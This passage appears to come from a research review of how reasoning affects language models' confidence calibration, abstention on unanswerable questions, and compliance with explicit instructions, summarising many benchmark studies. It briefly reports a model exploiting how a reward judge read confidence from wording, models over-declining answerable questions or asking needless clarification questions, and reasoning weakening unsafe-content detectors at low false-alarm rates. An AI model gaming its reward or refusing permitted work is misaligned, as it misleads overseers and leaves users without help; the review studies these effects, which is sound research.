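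That edit left only the steps that supported the final answer, so the model's overconfidence is unsurprising. The result still suggests that the model's confidence depends more on the difficulties it records while working on the question than on a separate act of introspection. Deleting phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model more overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.109, but raised its AUROC to 0.837. Its confidence still distinguished good answers from bad ones without these phrases, which mainly affected how high that confidence was.

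When Yoon and colleagues stopped the reasoning at successive tenths of its length, the reasoning models' stated confidence also generally became steadily more accurate, while the non-reasoning models' confidence showed no consistent improvement. Adding the word "Wait" to make a model continue past its natural stopping point did not reliably improve accuracy further.

### More reasoning effort

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, concluded that reasoning models are overconfident and that deeper reasoning makes them more so. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. These results are compatible with those of Yoon's group, because Mei and colleagues tested no non-reasoning models. A reasoning model can be overconfident but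 still less so than its non-reasoning counterpart, and the reasoning models in Yoon's study rarely stated confidence below 55%.

They ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and averaged the results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and cut calibration error by 5.5 points. The models were overconfident, so if their confidence had stayed the same, calibration error should have fallen by about as much as accuracy rose. It fell by about five points less, which suggests that confidence rose by about that much and that calibration improved only because accuracy rose faster. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, extra effort raised accuracy slightly and calibration error by more. Longer reasoning seldom supplies a fact that the model never learned, but it can make the model more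 confident in its guess.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so calibration error equals average confidence. Between low and high effort, it rose by seven points for o3-mini and by two for Claude. More reasoning therefore made both models more confident in these mistakes. It is unclear whether it also made the mistakes harder to spot, because confidence in correct answers may have risen just as much, and Mei and colleagues report calibration error but not AUROC.

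In another test, a fresh copy of the model read the first copy's reasoning trace and rated the answer again. Asking it to find flaws improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, particularly on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident, and the share of Claude's ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Average calibration improved with this request but worsened slightly with a neutral request to reconsider.

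### Before and after reasoning training

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of Qwen2.5 after successive kinds of training, whose effects cannot be seen by varying a model's effort setting. The first version was the "instruct" model, trained to follow instructions. The second was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate traces from that stronger model. The third was the distilled model after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. The results below are for the 32-billion-parameter models on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and on SimpleQA.

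| Version | AIME accuracy | AIME calibration error | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calibration error | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |

Distillation greatly reduced calibration error on AIME because accuracy rose sharply while average confidence stayed about the same. For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, which gives roughly 85% for the instruct version and 90% for the distilled one. Reinforcement learning then lowered average confidence to about 70%.

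The most informative test of a trade-off compares the distilled models before and after reinforcement learning, because each later model was trained directly from the earlier one. Across two model sizes and six sets of questions, AUROC rose in nine of the 12 comparisons, and the largest of the three falls was 0.016. On AIME, AUROC rose even though accuracy fell, so better performance cannot explain that rise. However, AIME supplied only 60 different questions, each asked five times, so small differences there mean little. Still, these results don't suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers damaged the models' ability to recognize their mistakes.

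On factual recall, however, the distilled models had higher calibration error than the instruct versions on both datasets. Part of the gap arises because the instruct models declined far more questions, and the score covers only attempted ones. On questions that both kinds of model attempted, the gap at 32 billion parameters is smaller, with an error of 0.591 for the instruct version and 0.640 for the distilled one, which falls to 0.600 after reinforcement learning. At 14 billion parameters more of the harm remains, with 0.598 for the instruct version and 0.684 after reinforcement learning. Among DeepSeek's much larger models, R1 had lower error on shared questions than the non-reasoning V3 (0.317 versus 0.496). Any loss of calibration on factual questions may therefore be limited to smaller models, although V3 and R1 are not a clean before-and-after pair.

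Zeng and colleagues do report one sign of a trade-off on reasoning tasks. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how precisely low confidence identifies errors, often fell after distillation. For the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, it fell from 0.959 to 0.753 because the model made fewer errors. Random confidence ratings would score, on average, the share of answers that are wrong, which fell from 90% to 34%. The model's margin over chance therefore grew from 0.06 to 0.41, and its AUROC also rose.

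### When false alarms must be rare

A model may also use its confidence to classify text written by others. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that detect unsafe messages and models that detect "hallucinated" answers (answers that a reference text does not support), each with and without reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the study used the probability of the label "Unsafe" as the model's score for a message.

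Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning generally raised overall accuracy. They also raised the score needed for a flag until no more than 1% of safe texts triggered it, because a service with millions of users cannot block one safe message in ten. At that threshold, a version of Llama-3-8B trained as a safety detector caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning, but only 13.8% with it.

A made-up example shows how a detector can become more accurate and yet catch less. Suppose it reads 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe texts.

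| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts scoring above 0.5 | 700 | 800 |
| Safe texts scoring above 0.5 | 250 | 150 |
| Accuracy with the cut-off at 0.5 | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Cut-off that leaves ten false alarms | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Unsafe texts scoring above that cut-off | 400 | 140 |

Reasoning corrects 100 missed detections and 100 false alarms, but most of the 150 false alarms that remain have scores close to 1. A cut-off of 0.999 removes all but ten of them, but it also rejects most of the correct detections. Without reasoning, there are more false alarms, but their scores are middling, so a cut-off of 0.90 removes nearly all of them. AUROC can hide this loss because it averages over every possible false-alarm rate. In one of the hallucination detectors, reasoning improved overall AUROC but lowered the ROC curve at false-alarm rates below 1%.

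With reasoning, the safety detector's scores bunched near 0 and 1, even when it was wrong. In one case, another model's probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Chegini and colleagues found a similar average rise across false alarms, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a false alarm is by definition a safe text that ended with a high score. Comparing the same detector with and without reasoning provides stronger evidence.

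Reasoning does not always have this effect. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, it raised the share of hallucinations that the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. QwQ wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers to begin with, so there were few confident false alarms to limit how many hallucinations it could catch. Averaging its scores with and without reasoning raised the share further, to 79.2%, because the direct answer keeps some of the doubt that reasoning removes.

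### Stated figures and token probabilities

Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared the stated scores with its token probabilities. The table shows the average share of unsafe texts caught at the 1% limit.

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

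Whether reasoning appears to make QwQ's confidence more or less accurate depends on whether that confidence is taken from token probabilities or stated by the model. This is likely because the reasoning trace has usually reached a conclusion by the time the model writes its label. The probability of the token "Unsafe" then mostly reflects whether that label follows from the trace, not how likely the trace is to be wrong. A stated figure can take into account doubts raised during the reasoning.

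Stated confidence has a different weakness, because models use only a few values. If more than 1% of safe texts get the highest value the model states, no cut-off can keep false alarms within the 1% limit, and the detector catches nothing. This probably explains why stated confidence scored zero on several test sets. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which three values accounted for over 75% of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better metacognitive efficiency.

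Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication*, found that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because that kind of training favours confident responses.

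### Allowing for skill

None of these experiments used the M-ratio, which adjusts for skill. Its values for language models also depend on the method used to measure confidence. Liu and colleagues report M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 when confidence is taken from token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 when models state it. The ranges come from different models and tasks, so the method may explain only part of the gap.

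Servajean and Servajean calculated M-ratios from stated confidence for three models on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model left some of its available evidence unused. GPT-5 reasoned at medium effort, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had its reasoning mode off. GPT-5's M-ratio was higher than DeepSeek's by 0.16 for judging sentiment and by 0.21 for telling spoken sentences from written ones. When the task was to tell whether a sentence was missing a "the", GPT-5's d' was more than twice that of either other model, yet its M-ratio was no lower than theirs. Since the M-ratio tends to fall as skill rises, this is a fairly hard test for the stronger model. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5 and DeepSeek differ in many other ways.

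Sha, Sun and others directly claim a trade-off in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (2026). In five experiments on 17 models from five series, larger models reasoned better but were no better at telling their correct answers from their errors, and in some series the smallest models were best at this. Sha and colleagues attribute this to long, deterministic reasoning traces, and say that distilling such traces into small models passes on the weakness.

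That does not seem to be a general effect of distillation. Zeng's and Yoon's groups made 18 comparisons between them of a distilled Qwen model with its instruct counterpart. AUROC was higher for the distilled model in 16 comparisons and lower by less than 0.01 in the other two. Greater skill may account for some of the gains but not all of them, since on NonambigQA the distilled model's AUROC was 0.03 higher even though its accuracy was 2.6 points lower.

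The finding may hold only for a narrower kind of task. Liu and colleagues point out that Sha's group used only digit-manipulation problems. Such problems often have one procedure, with few alternatives to weigh and little reason to backtrack, and Yoon's model based its confidence on the parts of the trace where it did those things. A long calculation with an unnoticed error also looks much like a correct one. This explanation would reconcile the two sets of results, but testing it requires an experiment that varies the type of problem while keeping the models and the measure the same.

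### Why the studies disagree

The designs differ in ways that explain much of the conflict.

| Study | Comparison | Source of confidence | Material | Allowance for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Related models, and one model with reasoning on or off | Stated, in ten bands | Facts and multi-step problems | Similar accuracy on the factual questions |
| Mei and colleagues | Effort levels within a model | Stated, 0–100 | Facts and multi-step problems | Separate analysis of questions always answered wrongly |
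| Zeng and colleagues | Stages of training | Stated, 0–100% | Facts and multi-step problems | None in the main results |
| Chegini and colleagues | One model with reasoning on or off | Mainly token probability | Unsafe and hallucinated text | False alarms held at 1% |
| Servajean and Servajean | Different models | Stated, 1–5 | Two-choice language judgements | Division by d' |

The type of question matters because reasoning can expose a mistake in a proof, by reaching a contradiction or a different result, far more easily than it can expose a false memory. Accuracy most affects calibration error, which falls whenever an overconfident model improves at its task. Higher accuracy therefore probably explains much of the large improvement on mathematics. The best evidence for a real gain in self-monitoring comes from results where AUROC rose while accuracy stayed level or fell. These results cover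 both factual and mathematical questions.

### More recent models

Most of the reasoning models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, but Cacioli's test battery, from April 2026, covers newer ones. It measures withdraw delta, which is the percentage of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the percentage of correct answers it withdraws. The delta was 39 percentage points for Claude Sonnet, 32 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 28 for GPT-5.4 and 11 for Gemma 27B. GLM-5 was the most accurate of the 20 models but ranked ninth on this measure, while Haiku ranked 13th for accuracy and second for monitoring. Cacioli describes the two rankings as roughly inverted. They show that a highly accurate model can be mediocre at monitoring its own answers, but because the models differ in much besides accuracy, they don't show that higher accuracy causes worse monitoring.

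*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after they reasoned. In most of them, higher confidence went with higher accuracy at both points. None of the nine consistently reasoned for longer on the questions where its confidence was low.

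## Do reasoning models answer questions they should decline?

Reasoning models often answer questions they should decline. Two open models from early 2025 did this much more often than the models they were built from. Later experiments suggest that reasoning mainly makes models more willing to answer, rather than worse at spotting a problem, and that training can undo much of the change.

A model has good reason to decline a question that has no proper answer or one whose answer it doesn't know. For example, someone might ask what dose of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The model has to examine the question to notice that the weight is missing, but it has to judge its own memory to recognize that it doesn't know an answer, so it could be good at one and poor at the other.

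### How AbstentionBench works

Meta's *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of unanswerable questions. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 such questions, along with answerable ones for comparison, and distinguishes six reasons to abstain.

| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics |
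| False premise | How fast winged leopards fly |
| Out-of-date knowledge | An event after the model's training data ends |
| Subjective question | A moral dilemma with no accepted answer |
| Missing context | A maths problem without its figures |
| Unclear intent | A question about "the president" that names no country |

Few datasets contained unanswerable maths and science questions, so Kirichenko and colleagues made their own from GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA-Diamond and the mathematical parts of MMLU. They picked problems that give information before the final question, then deleted that information. For instance, a problem in which Anna has 12 apples and gives away a third would become "How many apples does Anna have left?" The original problems stayed in the test, so a model that declines everything gains nothing overall. A fourth set, UMWP, contains word problems that other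 researchers had altered to be unanswerable.

Abstaining here means saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail, correcting a false premise or answering with sufficient caveats. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that are justified.

### Before and after reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-following models from which developers had made them.

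| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

Abstention recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24 points, which the paper reports as 24%. In relative terms, the drop was between 30% and 39%. Recall also fell on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The models often made up the missing information and worked out an answer from it.

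This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating written traces. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training.

| Tülu 3 stage | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
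| After imitating example answers | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After training on preferences | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After verifiable rewards | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Training with verifiable rewards reduced recall by only one or two points. A drop would make sense if giving no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing, which some researchers call the "hallucination tax". But this stage barely changed accuracy either, so it is weak evidence of what a much longer run of reinforcement learning would do. Most of the 24-point drop may come from imitation. Zeng and colleagues' results on factual questions fit this explanation, since their instruct models declined far more questions than the versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

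Training Tülu on example answers was particularly harmful for questions with missing context. Its recall on these dropped sharply at this first stage, before training with verifiable rewards began. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained few such questions, which would have given the model little chance to learn how to respond to incomplete maths problems.

### Larger reasoning budgets

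Kirichenko and colleagues varied reasoning effort within one model by interrupting s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. With a larger budget, the model solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention recall fell on UMWP and did not improve on the GSM8K questions. R1 Distill generally behaved the same way on the GPQA and MMLU questions. On the easier sets, it often finished within 512 tokens, so a higher limit made little difference.

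OpenAI's o1 showed no steady decline in recall as reasoning effort increased. On the GPQA questions, its recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the other two sets, recall varied by no more than three points across the settings. Over the whole benchmark, o1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, the same rate as Llama 3.3 70B, and was slightly more accurate on the answerable ones. So a reasoning model doesn't necessarily abstain less often than an ordinary one. However, there is no published version of o1 without the reasoning training, so we can't tell what that training changed.

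### Doubts about the measurement

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, judged which responses counted as abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time and identified 83% of the true abstentions. The human labels covered only responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, and only the general datasets, not the altered maths and science ones. If the judge missed abstentions more often in reasoning models' responses, the 24-point drop would be an overestimate. The judge's input also included whether the model should have abstained, which could have biased its verdicts towards the correct behaviour and raised every model's score.

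The set-up may have pushed the reasoning models towards an answer. They had 4,000 tokens for reasoning and 4,000 for the response. If a hard problem used up the reasoning budget, Kirichenko and colleagues forced a response, and for s1.1 they added "Final Answer:". That cue prompts the model for a result rather than a request for more information, and the ordinary Qwen model didn't receive it. Running s1.1 on the same traces with and without the cue would show how much of its 28-point drop the cue caused.

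A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it abstains when it should. Across the 18 post-trained models in the study, average accuracy and average abstention recall correlated at only about 0.2. Model size also made little difference. Recall was 66%, 64% and 68% for the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

The correlation can even change sign from one dataset to another. More accurate models abstained more on the GSM8K questions but less on FreshQA, which covers current affairs. This version of FreshQA counts a question as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024. A model usually can't tell that an answer changed after its training ended, so it fails the test if it confidently gives the last answer it knew. The negative correlation on FreshQA therefore reflects how up to date a model's knowledge is more than how well it monitors itself.

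Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or made a false assumption. The prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without a significant loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But an instruction can't give a model an ability it lacks, so the models must already have been able to recognize at least some of these problems. The reasoning traces also contained more doubt than the final answers did.

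### Worse at spotting the problem, or readier to answer?

A fall in recall can mean that a model has become worse at telling answerable from unanswerable questions, or that it now needs a stronger reason to decline. The rate of unnecessary abstentions helps distinguish the two, because a model that has only become more likely to answer will also decline fewer of the questions it should answer.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the numbers for such a check in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*. They study embodied question answering, in which a system watches video from inside a building, or explores the building itself, and answers questions about what is there. They first asked 50 people to write questions for such a system, and 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked information needed for an answer. They then paired 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that a system should decline,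 such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets.

Wu and colleagues compared the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text. The table shows Instruct first and Thinking second. The share of answerable questions that each version declined is derived from the precision and recall that Wu and colleagues report. d' counts a justified abstention as a hit and an unnecessary one as a false alarm.

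| Model size | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.6% → 25.6% | 11.9% → 8.6% | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| 4B | 27.9% → 27.1% | 6.7% → 6.1% | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| 8B | 33.9% → 27.0% | 7.5% → 5.3% | 1.03 → 1.01 |
| 32B | 31.3% → 21.7% | 4.5% → 2.0% | 1.21 → 1.28 |

Reasoning slightly improved recall in the smallest model and lowered it in the two largest. It also raised d' in the smallest model but changed it little in the others. The 32B Thinking model declined fewer of both the questions it should decline and those it should answer, which suggests a greater tendency to answer. Small differences in d' mean little because calculating it from one pair of rates assumes two bell curves of equal width, but these results don't suggest that reasoning made the models worse at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

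Models that answer too readily are still a problem for users. The 32B Thinking model answered 78% of the questions it should have declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best recall in the main comparison, at 42.8%, against 91.2% for people. It declined 86% of questions whose answer the video couldn't supply, such as who had put a vase on a table, but only 4% of questions that could refer to several objects. Its recall barely differed between the two settings that Wu and colleagues label as with and without thinking.

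The same check isn't possible for the AbstentionBench averages. Precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so unnecessary abstentions were rare enough that a tiny change in their number would have a large effect on d'. R1 Distill and s1.1 may have become worse at detecting gaps, more inclined to answer, or both.

### Reasoning effort and unknown facts in Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training intended to make the model decline questions when it doesn't know the answer. Reflection, the company that released Beam as an open-weight model in October 2026, generated short factual questions, such as who invented "Two-Alarm Chili", from web pages in Beam's own training data. It removed questions that were ambiguous, depended on the date or rested on a false premise. The report cites AbstentionBench for the effect of reasoning on unanswerable questions, but Beam's own test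 uses questions that have answers the model may not know.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows, and Beam at first rarely abstained. Reflection therefore began with examples, about two thirds of them abstentions and one third correct answers. The examples came from an earlier version of Beam, which had tried each question 16 times at each of six effort settings. Questions that this version mostly declined and never got right supplied the abstentions, and questions that it mostly got right and never got wrong supplied the correct answers.

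Beam then received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right was above 0.5. These questions made up about 3% of the tasks in this round of reinforcement learning. Reflection had earlier tried five levels of reward, which also depended on how confidently Beam phrased its answer, but Beam learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording.

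Before the reinforcement learning, Beam at high effort gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions it had declined at low effort. Afterwards, it gave wrong answers to 12%. Its accuracy on questions it had usually answered correctly stayed roughly stable, so it hadn't just learned to decline everything.

The 41% is good evidence that extra effort can turn an abstention into a mistake, but it counts only changes in that direction. Beam's responses vary between attempts, so a few questions would change from declined to wrong even without extra effort, and some would change the other way. The 41% and the 12% also describe different sets of questions, because Beam initially declined more questions after training. The drop to 12% is large enough that neither problem is likely to explain all of it. Extra reasoning had been leading Beam to guess on questions it would otherwise have declined,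 much as it raised o3-mini's confidence in answers that stayed wrong. A modest amount of training greatly weakened that tendency.

### The most accurate models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, tracks the same ability across the industry with *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so declining a question leaves the score unchanged. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions answered wrongly out of all those the model didn't get right. This measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined, which is different from how often its answers are wrong.

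When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading models have since improved a great deal. The top three score 54, 48 and 46 on the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly on that version, 68%, but is not among the best models at declining. Its net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% wrongly and leaves about 10% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Roughly one in four of Fable's definite answers is therefore wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

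The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If the penalty were about half as large, the two models would score roughly the same, and if it were smaller still, Fable would be the better choice. For medical doses, a user would want a far larger penalty than the net score uses.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the original version of the test, Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5, but had a higher hallucination rate. The two models' net scores were level.

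| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Wrong | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Declined or only partly answered | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |

Fable 5.1 gave full answers to 3.6% more of the questions, with correct and wrong answers increasing equally. Its hallucination rate would have risen to 67% even if it had got 1.8% more of the questions right and made no additional mistakes, because there would be fewer questions left that it couldn't answer. The remaining rise of more than five points came from additional wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 also scored higher than Opus 4.8 overall, by seven points, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain.

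These results do not establish that knowledge and restraint conflict. Carbon has both a high net score and a low hallucination rate, and the differences between the companies' models may reflect choices about when a model should guess. Willingness to decline also does not make up for missing knowledge. Beam's training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to the net score's 1, 0 and −1 on a different scale. Yet Beam scored only 10.8 on the public questions of the original test, while another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, scored 22.6. Reflection says that this training changes when Beam answers but does not change what it knows.

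### Declining too often

A low hallucination rate is not impressive by itself, because a useless model that declines every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and perfect abstention recall.

Instructions to be careful can make a model decline many answerable questions. When Wu and colleagues added a general prompt about abstention to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 29% to 76%, but the share of answerable questions it declined also rose, from 9% to 58%. A more detailed prompt made one exploring system decline almost every question, answerable or not. The AbstentionBench prompt did not cause such widespread abstention, so the result depends on the model, the wording and the task. Researchers who report a gain in recall should also report unnecessary abstentions.

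Training can also teach a model to decline for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on answerable and unanswerable questions, and its recall on the unanswerable ones rose from 27% to 83%, with a precision of 89%. But recall stayed at 83% when they replaced the video frames with random ones, and a version trained on the text alone reached 86%. A simple classifier using only the question's words did as well. The model had learned to associate certain words, such as "who", with unanswerable questions. Those cues can be unreliable in a real home, where the same question may be answerable in one room but not in another.

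Reflection saw a milder form of the problem in its Beam model. Some training tasks required Beam to ask a simulated user for missing details. Beam then began asking questions in ordinary conversations even when the user had already given enough information. Reflection had to add penalties for needless follow-up questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering.

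## Does longer reasoning make models break explicit instructions?

Longer reasoning makes models break some explicit instructions more often and others less often. The average effect is small when researchers switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Instruction-following worsens most clearly in small models trained only to get maths answers right, and improves most clearly in recent models that have to work out which of many instructions apply.

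Following instructions is only indirect evidence of self-monitoring, because a model that breaks a rule may have failed to detect the error, or detected it and not corrected it.

### Maths problems with extra constraints

The evidence for a trade-off comes largely from MathIF, a test that Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It has 420 maths problems, from primary-school sums to AIME competition questions, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. A model may have to answer in fewer than 500 words, write only in Chinese, avoid commas, or end with the exact words "Any other questions?". A response complies fully only if it obeys every constraint.

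Fu and colleagues tested 23 models, nearly all of them reasoning models. The most compliant, Qwen3-14B, followed every constraint on 50.71% of the maths problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 67.62% of the problems but followed every constraint on only 15.47%. Adding constraints also lowered accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy fell the most, from 52.86% to 31.67%.

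Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning skill and compliance with instructions conflict. They sorted the responses of four models by whether the answer was correct and whether it complied. Responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than those that were only correct or only compliant, and they infer that models often sacrifice one goal for the other.

That inference doesn't follow, because the same pattern appears when the two goals have nothing to do with each other. One of the four models, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 32.14% of the problems and complied on 27.86%. If correctness and compliance were independent, its responses would divide like this:

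| | Complied | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9% | 23% |
| Wrong | 19% | 49% |

Any model that scores below 50% on both measures will show this pattern by chance, and three of the four models do. The fourth, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, solved 51.90% and complied on 13.57%, so chance alone would make nearly equal shares of its responses both correct and compliant (7.0%) and only compliant (6.5%). If correctness and compliance conflicted, the share of responses that are both would fall below the product of the two rates, but Fu and colleagues don't make that comparison. They would also need to compare problems of equal difficulty, because models solve more problems and comply more often on the easiest set. This makes correctness and compliance occur together more often across the full set, which could hide a conflict.

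Across the 23 models, those with higher accuracy also tended to follow instructions better. Compliance correlates with accuracy at about 0.77 when accuracy is measured on problems without constraints, and at about 0.65 when it is measured on problems with them. Qwen3-32B had the highest accuracy and the third-highest compliance. This doesn't show that reasoning skill helps compliance, since a developer with better data and more computing power may improve both. But a user choosing among these models would rarely have to give up accuracy to get compliance, or the reverse.

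Fu and colleagues also divided the responses of three models into six groups by the length of the reasoning trace, and compliance fell as traces got longer. Difficulty could explain this too, because models write more on harder problems and comply less on them. The limit of 16,384 tokens per response may have added to the effect. A model that ran out of tokens before answering would probably fail both to solve the problem and to follow the instruction, and its trace would be among the longest.

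### Training on correct answers alone

The training experiments are stronger evidence because they compare versions of the same model. Fu and colleagues trained four small Qwen models on maths in several ways. In imitation training, the models learned from 18,000 traces in which QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, reached a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, they earned a reward when their final answer was correct. Compliance changed most in Qwen2.5-7B.

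| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Full compliance | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Imitation | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Compliance halved while accuracy more than doubled, but nearly all of the loss in compliance came from imitation. The reinforcement learning that followed raised accuracy by almost ten points and changed compliance on only one of 420 problems. Tülu 3 also became much less likely to abstain on questions with missing context during the imitation stage. However, reinforcement learning without imitation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's compliance by more than five points.

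The last row shows that compliance doesn't fall by a fixed amount for each point of accuracy gained. This version gained 11 points of accuracy and kept most of its compliance, even though the format reward was worth only 0.1 and had nothing to do with the user's constraints. The model earned that reward by marking off its reasoning from its answer.

Across the four models, compliance fell in 15 of the 16 trained versions. In the three models other than Qwen2.5-7B, it never fell by more than about two points, or nine problems, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single result. Before training, all four models already failed to comply on at least 84% of the problems. The experiment shows that maths training can reduce compliance in models that already comply poorly. It is much weaker evidence about models whose developers have already trained them to follow instructions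 well, or about training that also rewards compliance.

Fu and colleagues tested the role of length by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on response length. Responses over the limit received no reward, which encouraged shorter ones.

| Longest response allowed in training | Full compliance | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13% |
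| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

The shortest limit gave the best compliance and the worst accuracy, as a trade-off would predict. Results at the intermediate limits fit that pattern less well. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained almost four points of accuracy and complied on one fewer problem. Doubling the limit to 8,000 then lowered compliance by 2.6 points without improving accuracy. The best and worst compliance results differ by only 20 problems, which chance could plausibly produce.

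### Distance from the instruction

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning traces make models worse at following instructions by putting more text between the instruction and the answer. They ran two experiments on this without training the models further.

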